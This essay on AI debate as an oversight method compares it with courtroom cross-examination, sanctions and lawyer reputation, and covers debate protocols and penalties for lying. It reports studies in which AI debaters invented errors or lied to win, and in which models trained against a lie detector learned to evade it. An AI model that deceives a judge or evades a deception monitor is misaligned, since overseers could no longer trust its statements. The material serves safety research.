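If Bob asks Alice directly what she means by a claim, she can see his line of attack and pick the meaning that defeats it. Barnes and Christiano therefore let him question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim. The copy hasn't seen anything since, so it can't adapt its answer to his later moves. Bob gets the answer before deciding what to attack. If Alice later uses another meaning, he shows the judge the contradiction.

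Questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long, and the questioning took place outside the main debate, so the judge read only the exchanges that a debater quoted. If the copy gives no definite answer, for instance by calling the question badly framed, Bob can quote that too when Alice relies on the claim.

Bob can easily explain the primes to the judge without cross-examination, but a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble was harder. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the surrounding water spills over. If "its displacement" means the water displaced by the ice alone, it does increase, but the total need not. If it includes the water displaced by the air, an increase would make the water rise, but there is no increase. Explaining this switch in a 250-character message is difficult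 and didn't reliably work in practice. Questioning an earlier copy of the debater forces the debater to choose one meaning first.

Barnes and Christiano suggested letting a debater ask its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This could be unfair to an honest debater, because a model that gives a careless answer 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten tries. The judge should see all ten answers, or at least how many agreed. Courts let a witness explain an inconsistency, and a debater should probably be allowed to do the same, but the judge needs to know that the debater had seen the attack before explaining.

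### Checking an answer too large to write down

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle more questions. Suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The map has more countries than anyone could list, but a short rule determines which ones are neighbours. Alice can't write out the colouring, but Bob can ask one copy of her for a country's colour and another copy for its neighbour's.

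If no such colouring exists and Alice's copies answer consistently, at least one pair of neighbours must have the same colour. Bob finds such a pair and shows it to the judge. If the copies are inconsistent, he asks several of them about the same country until two disagree. No copy knows what Bob has asked the others, so it can't adjust its answers to match theirs.

Problems like this belong to the class NEXP, where the proof of a yes answer may be exponentially long. NEXP contains everything in PSPACE, the limit of the original debate game, and probably much more. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit Barnes and Christiano with extending debate to NEXP, but note that the extension assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob would need that power to find the matching pair on an extremely large map.

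Training poses a further difficulty. A dishonest debater does best if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, cannot. Barnes and Christiano compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. They thought such a game might have no stable best strategy, so training might produce strange behaviour.

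### Imitating copies with teams of people

People can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Barnes and Christiano proposed an approximation using two teams of two. One member of each team debates while the other waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge him with a question. Bob answers it, and so does his partner, who reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and can use any notes Bob made at the time. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. Alice's team wins the debate if the guess is correct.

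An honest Bob and his partner should give similar answers, while an answer that Bob has adapted to the later argument should stand out. Barnes and Christiano had not tested the method when they published it.

One reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time. A team with a 20% chance of winning the debate should therefore challenge even an innocent answer, which raises its chance to 50%. Making the team lose after a wrong guess wouldn't deter it, because it would probably lose anyway. Requiring the partner to guess correctly on five separate questions would cut the chance of a lucky win to about 3%. But a partner who recognises a real change of meaning 80% of the time would then succeed only about a third of the time.

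Another reader suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question and letting Alice win if Bob and his partner disagree. Bob and his partner could agree in advance to answer "yes" to everything, so the rules might have to negate the question for one of them. Alice could also ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree. These problems arise mostly because the debaters are human. With AI debaters, software can restore the earlier copy and ask it directly, although someone still has to decide whether two differently worded answers conflict.

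### Disputing a single step

Barnes and Christiano's protocol could require an honest debater to do an impossible amount of computation. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs to do only modestly more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge does much less. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of her solution, the other names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

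Human judgements are rarely so definite. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest statistically. People may disagree about whether a study is clearly flawed, so Alice has to predict how likely a person is to say that it is. Each step then works as follows:

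1. Alice states a probability, such as 75%, that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each obtain a number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either number is truly random, so is the result.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer to this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
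4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes Alice's probability.
5. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to human raters repeatedly. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Bob never objects, the answer to the last step decides the debate. Here the copies supply fair random numbers, and Bob's objection serves as a hostile question.

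The number of human judgements depends on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in individual judgements, as ρ does in prover-estimator debate. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers to measure the raters' share, where d is 150K rounded up, and rejects Alice's figure if it differs from that share by 1/(4d) or more.

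Even with K equal to 1, this requires about 20 million answers to a single question to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a developer would presumably accept a cruder test. A hundred raters can usually distinguish 75% from 60%. But a wider tolerance lets Alice lean further at each step without losing, and these leans can add up or, as Holland and colleagues found, convey something that nobody debated.

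The human effort required also grows with the square of K. In an argument of 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100 before the protocol saves much of that effort, and if every step is essential, K can be as high as 10,000. The protocol guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 65 independent debates would raise this to 95%.

During training, the debaters predict human answers themselves, and real raters see only the disputed steps. Once the system is in use, there are no raters, and the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this requires Alice to be able to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and both debaters to predict human judgement very accurately. Their theorem also assumes that human judgement is correct on average, and extending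 it to judges with systematic errors was still an open problem.

Doubly-efficient debate gives each prover an opponent because the classic theorems about verifying a single powerful prover fail when the computation relies on outside judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since presented doubly-efficient protocols with one prover for computations of this kind. Some tasks that seemed to need a second debater may therefore not need one.

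### When the judge asks the questions

A protocol can also let the judge question the debaters, as an inquisitorial judge questions witnesses. Khan and colleagues tried this with their AI debaters but found no clear gain in accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges often went wrong because their questions failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

An opponent who has read the story often knows which question would expose the lie, but a judge who hasn't read it doesn't. This fits the results of Block and colleagues' laboratory trials. The debater answering the judge has also seen the whole debate, so it can fit its reply to its current argument. Letting the judge question an earlier copy of the debater would remove that advantage, but the judge still wouldn't know what to ask. Judges' questions may be useful, though, for clearing up something they didn't understand.

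### What a lawyer cannot do to a witness

Courts try to stop witnesses from adjusting their stories to fit each other's. Under Rule 615, which DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023* (2023) reproduces, a party can have witnesses excluded from the courtroom so that they don't hear one another testify. The witnesses may still have talked beforehand, and a witness who is asked the same question again remembers having answered it.

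An examiner can question a hundred copies of an AI debater separately and at the same time, then delete all memory of the questions. The examiner can also ask the same question with and without a misleading suggestion to see whether the answer changes. The children in the cross-examination experiments recovered their accuracy when someone neutral questioned them again a week later. With a model, the examiner can put the neutral question to a fresh copy immediately.

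Agreement between copies of a model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. The copies share the same training, which may have taught them all the same false story, much as a lawyer might coach several witnesses together. Cross-examination can make that story specific enough for Bob to attack, but he still has to know which part is false.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models that question an earlier copy of their opponent. Recent debate experiments still mostly use speeches. In one version of the debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, two debaters argue for three rounds and are told to point out flaws, answer criticism and never concede.

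In related work on questioning a single model, *Telling FIBS* (2026) adds follow-up questions to honest and deceptive exchanges to study probes, simple classifiers used to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The thirteen kinds of question include asking whether the model was truthful, asking for its sources, and pressing it for specifics or implications. One kind comes only after one to three unrelated questions. Another model wrote about half of the questions to fit each conversation, and the rest were fixed. The roughly 120,000 follow-up answers can be honest or deceptive whatever the original answer was, so a detector can't simply treat a model that lied once as still lying.

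An examiner can also read a model's internal activity while it answers, which no lawyer can do to a witness. However, the deceptive follow-up answers in this collection came from templates or from models acting under hidden instructions. A debater that learned during training to survive cross-examination might behave differently, and the questions would have to come from an opponent that is also competing to win.

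### The missing witness

Dan's lawyer can cross-examine Priya, a witness under oath, but not the prosecutor. AI debate has no separate witness, which leaves only the opposing advocate to question. Its answers are therefore best treated as commitments the questioner can hold it to, rather than as testimony about what the source says.

A designer could add a witness by giving the source to a third copy of the model, which takes no side and answers questions from both debaters. The designer could reward the witness for accuracy on practice questions with known answers. Before relying on the witness, the designer should repeat Zajac and Hayne's experiment by having one debater try to talk it out of every answer, then count how many correct answers the witness keeps.

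## Penalising false statements that are caught

Cross-examination may expose a false statement, but exposure deters lying only if a debater loses more from being caught than it gains from the lies that go unnoticed. That depends on the size of the penalty and on the detection probability, the chance that whoever imposes the penalty recognises the statement as false. Lawyers call a court's penalties for misconduct sanctions.

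### Who can be punished in court

Suppose the landlord with the burst pipe testifies that nobody warned him about it, although he had read the plumber's report. This is perjury if he knows the statement is false and it matters to the case. Under federal law he could go to prison for up to five years. Other rules apply to his lawyer, or to anyone who obstructs the court:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it forbids | Usual penalty |
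|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Witnesses | Deliberate, important lies under oath | Prison or a fine |
| ABA Model Rule 3.3 | Lawyers in court | Knowingly false statements and evidence | Professional discipline, up to disbarment |
| ABA Model Rule 8.4(c) | Lawyers anywhere | Dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation | Professional discipline, up to disbarment |
| Federal Rule 11 | Lawyers and parties who file papers in civil cases | Claims made without a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law | A fine or the opponent's legal costs |
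| Contempt | Anyone | Disobeying or obstructing the court | A fine or jail |

A witness who misremembers hasn't committed perjury, but Rule 11 can penalise a lawyer who sincerely believed a false claim and failed to check it. Rule 11 is the easier standard to apply to an AI debater because a judge can often find out what the debater could have checked, but not what it believed.

Perjury doesn't cover misleading answers that are literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have pressed him for a direct answer.

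Perjury makes up well under 1% of federal criminal cases. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the witness knew the statement was false, and they have little reason to charge a witness who lied to help the prosecution. Judges sometimes give longer sentences to convicted defendants who lied at their trials, so the number of perjury cases understates how often lying is punished. The share of lying witnesses who are caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many lie.

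### Two changes to Rule 11

The original Rule 11, from 1938, allowed penalties only for bad faith, and judges rarely used it. A 1983 amendment introduced the duty of reasonable inquiry and obliged judges to penalise every violation. Lawyers then accused each other of violations far more often, partly because the penalty was frequently an order to pay the accuser's legal fees.

A 1993 amendment weakened the penalties under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Judges may now choose whether to impose a sanction, and any money normally goes to the court. A lawyer accused by an opponent also gets 21 days to withdraw the disputed claim without penalty. Justice Scalia objected that this left lawyers with nothing to lose by filing reckless claims.

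Studies of the rule provide more evidence about its side effects than about deterrence. In 1989 a task force of the federal Third Circuit, led by the law professor Stephen Burbank, found that judges had granted about 47% of the sanctions requests against civil rights plaintiffs, compared with about 8% of those against other plaintiffs. The sample was small, and the civil rights claims may have been weaker. But these plaintiffs often have to sue before they can get the evidence they need, so a strict duty to investigate first may penalise honest claims.

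The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, also surveyed judges. Around 1990, about 80% wanted to keep the strict rule. In 2005, 87% preferred the milder version that had replaced it. Judges seem to like whichever rule they are used to, so their approval is weak evidence that either one prevented false claims.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Invented citations are a useful current test of sanctions, because anyone can look up a court case and find that it doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, but the two lawyers initially stood by them. Rule 11 requires legal arguments to have a basis in existing law, and the judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court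 Records*). He fined the two lawyers $5,000.

In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with a barrister who had cited five non-existent cases. It heard the matter together with another in which 18 of 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist. The court warned that its powers ranged from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It decided the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but referred her to her regulator instead.

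The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity about *Mata* to deter other lawyers, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held about 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

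These totals can't show that sanctions have failed. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, and 1% contain an invented case that a court notices. The next year they file 100,000, but sanctions have made them more careful and the rate drops to 0.3%. The number of documents caught still triples, from 100 to 300. Courts may also be noticing a larger share of invented cases, since Charlotin and others now offer software that checks citations. To measure deterrence, researchers would need the error rate among AI-assisted filings, including errors that nobody caught.

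The recent fall in cases is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools, but some of it may also come from a delay in recording cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases in the database from earlier years, over 200 more than it held in total last December. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin must have added many older cases this year, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

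Penalties also vary widely with who is responsible. Of the 50 latest decisions in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves. None of those 28 led to a monetary penalty, and most led to a warning or nothing. Lawyers were responsible in 18 cases, of which nine led to monetary penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 and several were still undecided. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers.

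A fine imposed on a stranger won't deter someone who files one lawsuit and doesn't know that chatbots invent cases. Penalties in AI training, however, change the model that made the false statement, whether the statement was a lie or a careless error, so they may reduce both.

### Penalties for lying in the laboratory

Researchers can observe every lie in the laboratory, which makes deterrence easier to measure. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins asked people to predict a coin toss they couldn't see, with advice from a speaker who knew the result. The speaker sometimes earned money when the listener was right and sometimes when the listener was wrong.

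Listeners had good reason to ignore a speaker who profited from their mistakes. But when Lupia and McCubbins introduced a large enough penalty for lying, or a high enough chance that the true result would be revealed, such speakers mostly told the truth and listeners mostly believed them. The researchers concluded that these conditions can make a speaker trustworthy even when the speaker's and listener's interests conflict.

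Cheryl Boudreau used the same idea in experiments with maths problems, including the contests between opposed experts that she ran with McCubbins. Their 2009 article *Competition in the Courtroom* reports that people with weak maths skills still did worse than those with strong skills when they heard only the two experts' answers. Adding a penalty for lying or a threat of verification closed the gap, as did letting the experts exchange reasons. These measures did much less to close the gap between hard and easy problems, which is discouraging for AI debate because it is meant for problems that the judge finds hard.

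The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could penalise every lie without penalising any true statements by mistake. The results show that people respond to a reliable penalty, but not how they would respond to one from a judge who can be fooled.

A penalty also makes uncaught lies more dangerous. If the judge believes statements more readily because lying is punishable, an uncaught lie becomes more persuasive. A designer should therefore tell the judge how often the system catches lies.

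### Should a debater caught lying lose?

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish a debater whose opponent had shown it to be misleading, even if that left the original question unanswered. Michael and colleagues describe this as a rule that the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. Under this rule, the best debaters will never lie if lies are easier to refute than truths.

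The rule is simple to apply because the judge only has to settle one disputed statement, not weigh both cases as a whole. It also suits the original game, in which both debaters may choose the true answer. In the physics debates, judges were similarly told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. That assumption is harmless in theory, where all that matters is whether a liar can beat an honest opponent. Early in training, however, both debaters may lie, and the verdict then depends on who gets caught first. This may still favour the debater that lies less, but the judge learns little about which answer is correct.

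Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because honest debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the story, and because judges can't always tell whether someone has lied. They asked judges only for the probability that each answer was correct.

Their judges still usually decided strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In some debates, the dishonest side persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied. In others, the honest debater had made a mistake, and in at least one, the honest debater lied because it seemed the best way to win.

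Judges learned of a falsehood by the honest side in only 8% of the debates they decided wrongly. This figure leaves out debates in which the honest side was caught saying something false but still won, which was possible because judges were free to forgive mistakes. Under a rule that any debater caught in a falsehood automatically loses, the honest side would have lost those debates too.

A judge learns more from catching a lie than from failing to find one. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, it rarely fooled judges, but they rejected its answer 26% of the time when it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges a clear signal, while an honest adviser could never fully remove their doubts.

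Michael and colleagues expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. This seems right as far as misreadings are concerned, because better debaters should make fewer of them. It is less clear for false accusations, because better debaters may also be better at making an honest opponent look like a liar.

An automatic rule also gives an honest debater a reason to defend a mistake. Irving and colleagues considered using a different agent for each turn, so that nobody would have to defend an earlier agent's misstatement. A simpler remedy is to let debaters correct themselves. Federal law can protect witnesses from prosecution if they admit a falsehood during the same proceeding, but in most courts only if the lie has not yet affected the case and is not about to come out. Rule 11 instead gives a party 21 days to withdraw a filing after the opponent objects. Copying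 Rule 11 would let a debater try a lie and withdraw it if challenged, so it seems better to forgive only corrections made before any challenge.

### How often a liar must be caught

Suppose a dishonest debater wins 15% of its debates if it says nothing false, and 60% if it tells a lie that nobody catches. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others. Let d be the detection probability and F an extra fine, measured in wins. A debater that is caught always loses. Lying then pays if

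0.60 × (1 − d) − F × d > 0.15.

With no fine, lying benefits a debater until the detection probability reaches 75%. At that point, the liar goes uncaught in 25% of debates and wins 60% of those, so its overall win rate is 15%, the same as without lying. With a fine equal to one win, lying stops being beneficial at a detection probability of about 28%.

If the judge disregards an exposed lie and decides the debate on everything else, lying improves a debater's chance of winning at any detection probability below 100%. A debater that is caught still has the 15% chance of winning it would have had without the lie.

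The temptation to lie is greatest for a debater that expects to lose. A debater that would win half its debates without lying stops benefiting from the same lie when the probability of detection reaches about 17%, even with no fine. Irving and colleagues foresaw that a losing debater might lie as a gamble, as a losing Go player starts a risky fight. They suggested that the judge award a graded score instead of a simple win, so that a debater would not benefit from gambles that lower its average result.

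Michael and colleagues did something similar by scoring each debater as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave its answer. A successful lie that raises this probability from 15% to 60% gains the debater two points. If the lie is caught and the probability falls from 15% to 1%, the debater loses about 3.9 points. With these numbers, lying no longer raises the debater's expected score once the chance of being caught reaches about 34%, so this scoring deters lying almost as well as a fine of one win.

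Detection also depends on when a debater lies. An opponent can't reply to a false claim in the last speech, although software or a later audit might still catch it. Michael and colleagues recommend making debaters always argue as if another round might follow. In their debates, the judge decided when to stop, so a debater never knew which speech would be its last. But if the judge stopped after one round, neither debater had a chance to expose the other's lies.

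### When honest debaters are punished

So far the calculation assumes that the judge never mistakes a true statement for a lie. Now suppose the judge wrongly finds that a truthful debater has lied in 5% of debates. In the example, the honest debater wins 85% of its debates if neither side lies. A wrongful finding costs it that chance of winning as well as the fine:

| Penalty | Detection needed, no wrongful findings | Detection needed, 5% wrongful findings | Honest debater's loss per 100 debates |
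|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the debate | 75% | 76% | 4 wins |
| Losing plus a fine of one win | 28% | 32% | 9 wins |
| Losing plus a fine of three wins | 13% | 17% | 19 wins |

Mistaking true statements for lies weakens deterrence because a debater gains less from telling the truth if it may be punished anyway. These mistakes can also make honest debaters say less. If each true statement has a 1% chance of being judged a lie, a debater that makes ten true statements has almost a 10% chance of being punished. The debater can reduce that risk by leaving out the details the judge most needs.

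Courts reduce wrongful punishment by requiring stronger proof to convict a witness of perjury than to disbelieve the same witness in a civil case. A debate judge could likewise disregard a statement that is probably false but impose a fine only if the evidence is overwhelming. Debaters who lie would also be fined less often, so the fine would need to be larger.

Designers also have to decide who receives the fine. If it goes to the opponent, they are rewarded whenever a false accusation succeeds, much as the 1983 version of Rule 11 rewarded lawyers for accusing each other. It would be safer to deduct the fine from the liar without giving it to anyone. The opponent would still have a reason to expose real lies, because doing so wins the debate.

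Careful checks of a few debates could work better than hasty checks of all of them. Suppose auditors examine one debate in 20, chosen at random afterwards, and catch every lie in it. A penalty of about 8.4 wins would then be enough to cancel the expected gain from the lie in the example. If the auditors wrongly penalise 1% of the honest debaters they examine, an honest debater loses, on average, less than half a win per 100 debates. However, a rare, large penalty is a noisy training signal, so a model might need very many debates to learn from it.

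### Training a model against a lie detector

Treating the detection probability as fixed may be reasonable for a single debate, but not for training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when developers penalise detected lies. A single model, usually a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, answered questions about information it had been given, without any debate.

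In one example, a phone app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says that everything is normal. The lie detector, a probe on the model's internal activity, flags answers that look deceptive.

Cundy and Gleave assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. With these values, lying should score no better than telling the truth once the detector catches a third of lies. But when the model generated its own answers during training, it lied in over 85% of them until the detector caught roughly 70% to 75% of lies. In one run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, compared with 8% when the detector caught 95%.

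The simple calculation probably fails because the detector's rate is an average over lies that the model didn't choose. The model can try many answers, find the kinds of lies that the detector misses, and tell only those. Cundy and Gleave found that the models did evade the detector they had trained against. The values also reached the model indirectly, through simulated choices between answers and a second model that learned to predict those choices, so the break-even point was never certain to be exactly one third.

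Training on ready-made pairs of answers, rather than the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also helped when the detector caught about 70% of lies. Both measures limit how far the model can search for lies the detector misses, but may also limit how much it improves at its task.

Detecting more lies also meant flagging more true answers. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged one true answer in a thousand, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged one in a hundred. In Cundy and Gleave's design, a more careful reviewer looks at every flagged answer, which prevents most wrongful penalties. They recommend a detection rate above 90% and a separate detector, never used in training, to check whether the model has learned to evade the first.

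An opposing debater might be harder to evade than this detector, which stayed the same throughout training, because if one debater discovers a new kind of lie, the other can learn to expose it. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which they thought would make deliberate lies trivial to discover. But the debater who discovers a lie would still have to convince the judge, and a judge who can't follow the proof won't impose the penalty.

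### What recent training systems penalise

Debate training systems mostly reward winning or a correct final answer, and their explicit penalties don't cover false statements as such. Kenton and colleagues penalise debaters only for exceeding the word limit and for formatting faults. A debater gets −1 if it fails to separate its private reasoning from its visible response, and Alice, who solves the maths problem, also loses reward if she doesn't mark a final answer.

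Whether training reduced false statements depended on whether they helped the debater win. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob, the critic, to mislead a weakened judge. Alice learned to ignore her instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers won more often. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing him.

*MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics to answer a question correctly after reading several other models' answers. The reward is adjusted for how many of those models were correct, so a critic gains most by being right when they are wrong and loses if it does worse than they do. This gives it no reason to talk anyone out of a correct answer. But the developer must already know the correct answers, and a critic isn't penalised for supporting the right answer with a false argument.

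Cundy and Gleave's system penalises falsehood itself, but only in a single model and only when a statement directly contradicts information the model has been given. No published system appears to do this for trained debaters.

Invented quotations would be the easiest place to start. Software can compare every passage that Bob attributes to Alice with what she wrote, so it would catch nearly every invented quotation. Losing the debate would then be enough to deter the lie in the example, without a further fine. If the critic may correct a quotation that fails the check, the program need only penalise the critic for submitting a false version again. The same approach would work for arithmetic and code. Claims about what a passage implies still need a judge, and a developer should measure how often the judge condemns true statements before introducing fines for such claims.

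## Using reputation across many cases

A lawyer who lies can be fined once for it, but one who expects to appear before the same judges for years also risks losing their trust in every later case.

### Who has a reputation to lose

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides court users into "one-shotters", such as a divorcing spouse or someone injured in a car crash, and repeat players, such as insurance companies and prosecutors. The typical repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough money to think about the long run. It can settle cases that might set an unfavorable precedent and fight those that might set a favorable one.

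A repeat player can have a reputation for something other than honesty. Galanter's repeat player has to maintain its "credibility as a combatant", meaning that opponents believe its threats. Court staff can also mistake familiarity for reliability. Galanter quotes an observer of debt cases who noticed that a court clerk was more receptive to the creditor's version of events than the debtor's, simply because he knew the creditor but not the debtor.

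### Lawyers who let their clients trust each other

Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, explain how reputation could make lawyers more candid. In their example, two people dispute $100, and each can either disclose everything or hide what hurts her case. If one hides evidence, the other has to spend $15 to uncover part of it. When both disclose, each gets $50, and when both hide, each gets $35. If only one hides, she gets $70 and the other gets $15. Whatever the other does, each does better by hiding, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hide and each gets $15 less than if both had disclosed.

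Lawyers might solve this problem for two clients who will never meet again and can't solve it with promises. Suppose the plaintiff hires a lawyer known for openness. The plaintiff soon learns whom the defendant has hired, because lawyers' names appear on the first court papers. If the defendant has chosen a "gladiator", the plaintiff can switch to one cheaply. If the defendant has also chosen an open lawyer, both clients will probably keep their lawyers, because a later replacement would have to learn the whole case at the client's expense.

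A client may still press her lawyer to hide something. Hiding it would gain her $20 in the example, but the lawyer will refuse if a reputation for openness is worth more than that in future fees. The opposing lawyer doesn't have to prove misconduct to a court, only recognise it and tell colleagues. Colleagues can therefore use reputation to punish conduct that is too ambiguous for formal sanctions, though a lawyer they wrongly suspect gets no hearing.

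The arrangement fails if one client matters more to the lawyer than everyone else's opinion. Gilson and Mnookin mention a law firm that reportedly earned 60% to 70% of its revenue from one client and didn't discover that client's fraud. Two lawyers can also collude to prolong a case so that both earn more in fees. A large firm has more reputation to lose than a lawyer working alone, which helps with both problems, but the firm then has to control its own lawyers.

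Some clients prefer combative lawyers. When opponents complained about the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell in the 1980s, its chairman reportedly answered that "clients like a law firm that's aggressive". Gilson and Mnookin contrast commercial litigation, which many lawyers thought had become more adversarial, with the cooperative habits of some leading family lawyers in California. They list the size of the legal market as one factor in cooperation. Lawyers in a small speciality meet again and hear about each other, while a lawyer in a big city may never face the same opponent twice.

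Later work gives little reason to think that reputation has made American litigation less adversarial. Marcus (2013), in *Cooperation and Litigation*, suspects that litigators are more adversarial than ever. *To Have and Have Not*, a study of historical court records, found that people who sued tended to work in occupations where a reputation for uncooperative litigation was probably an advantage.

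### What experience is worth at the Supreme Court

If judges trust lawyers who have a reputation to protect, experienced lawyers should win more often. McGuire (1995) argued in *Repeat players in the Supreme Court* that a lawyer who expects to return to the US Supreme Court has good reason to give the justices accurate information, and that the justices can therefore rely on it. Petitioners, who ask the Court to overturn a decision, won about 65% of the cases he studied, but 73% to 75% when their lawyer was more experienced than the opposing lawyer. Experienced lawyers may also win because they are more skilled, have more resources or choose better cases.

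Case selection makes it particularly hard to tell how much reputation helps the Solicitor General, whose office represents the federal government in the Supreme Court. Galanter cites research by Scigliano, who attributes some of the office's success to the trust it has earned by bringing few appeals, writing competent briefs and showing independence from the rest of the government. The office took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. It won about 70% of its appeals, hardly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. When its opponents appealed in 1964–66, the office won 56% of the time, although the side defending a decision usually won only about a third of cases. Choosing strong appeals can't easily explain that, since its opponents chose these cases, but skill or justices' agreement with the government's position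 could.

Nelson and Epstein (2022), in *Human Capital in Court*, dealt with several of these alternatives. They studied 1,080 cases in which a lawyer opposed the Solicitor General's office, so every lawyer faced a similarly strong opponent. They compared experienced lawyers with first-timers who had similar education and connections and argued for the same kind of side. Having argued before the Supreme Court previously raised a lawyer's chance of winning each justice's vote by about 11 percentage points and the chance of winning the case by nearly 14. The effect on winning the case was statistically significant in the matched set, but not in the full set with the same controls.

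To check for case selection, Nelson and Epstein looked at cases where a new lawyer took over between the petition and the oral argument. The new lawyers were about as likely to be novices as veterans, so veterans didn't seem to be taking over the promising cases. Having clerked at the Court or worked for a Washington firm made virtually no difference. This is good evidence that experience itself helps, but it can't show whether the justices trusted veterans more or veterans argued better.

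A broader study by George, Yoon and Gulati, covering 4,599 lawyers who represented private parties between 1970 and 2023, found a smaller advantage. The legal writer Lat reports in *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* that first-time lawyers for petitioners won 55.2% of cases against other first-timers and 51.8% against lawyers with more than ten appearances. Lawyers won 56.0% of the time on their tenth appearance and 56.6% on their twenty-fifth or later, so any further trust they earned after the tenth had little effect. These comparisons don't adjust for the strength of each case or the client's resources.

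Lawyers who leave the Solicitor General's office don't seem to keep its high success rate. *The Success of Former Solicitors General in Private Practice* (Black and Owens, 2016) compared cases matched on the lawyers' experience, the parties' resources, the justices' ideology and signs of case quality, and found that the office's former lawyers won no more often than others. This may be because the justices trust the office rather than the individual, but it could also be because the office has colleagues review every brief and can choose which cases to appeal. Owens and Wohlfarth (2014) found that American states also win more often when they use lawyers from a formal solicitor general's office, even after allowing for resources, and they credit teamwork and professionalism.

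Black and Owens also describe research that tried to measure credibility through the wording of briefs. Petitioners whose briefs used little emotional language were 29% more likely to win a justice's vote, and respondents whose briefs used little were twice as likely to win one. The researchers think emotional language costs lawyers credibility, but lawyers with weak cases may also be more likely to use it. Either way, a justice can react to a brief's wording without knowing anything about the lawyer's past.

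None of these studies isolates trust based on past honesty. To do that, researchers would have to show judges the same brief under the names of lawyers with different records. They could easily do this with AI judges by giving them identical debate transcripts with different invented track records.

### When future losses outweigh a lie

Take the lie from the calculation about fines, which gains 0.45 of a win if it goes uncaught, and suppose that nobody can discover it until after the verdict. If someone does discover it, later judges trust the advocate less, which costs 0.05 of a win in every later case. Let p be the detection probability, L the loss per later case and g the gain. The discount factor δ is the value today of a win in the next case, as a fraction of a win now. Reputation deters the lie if

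p × L × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

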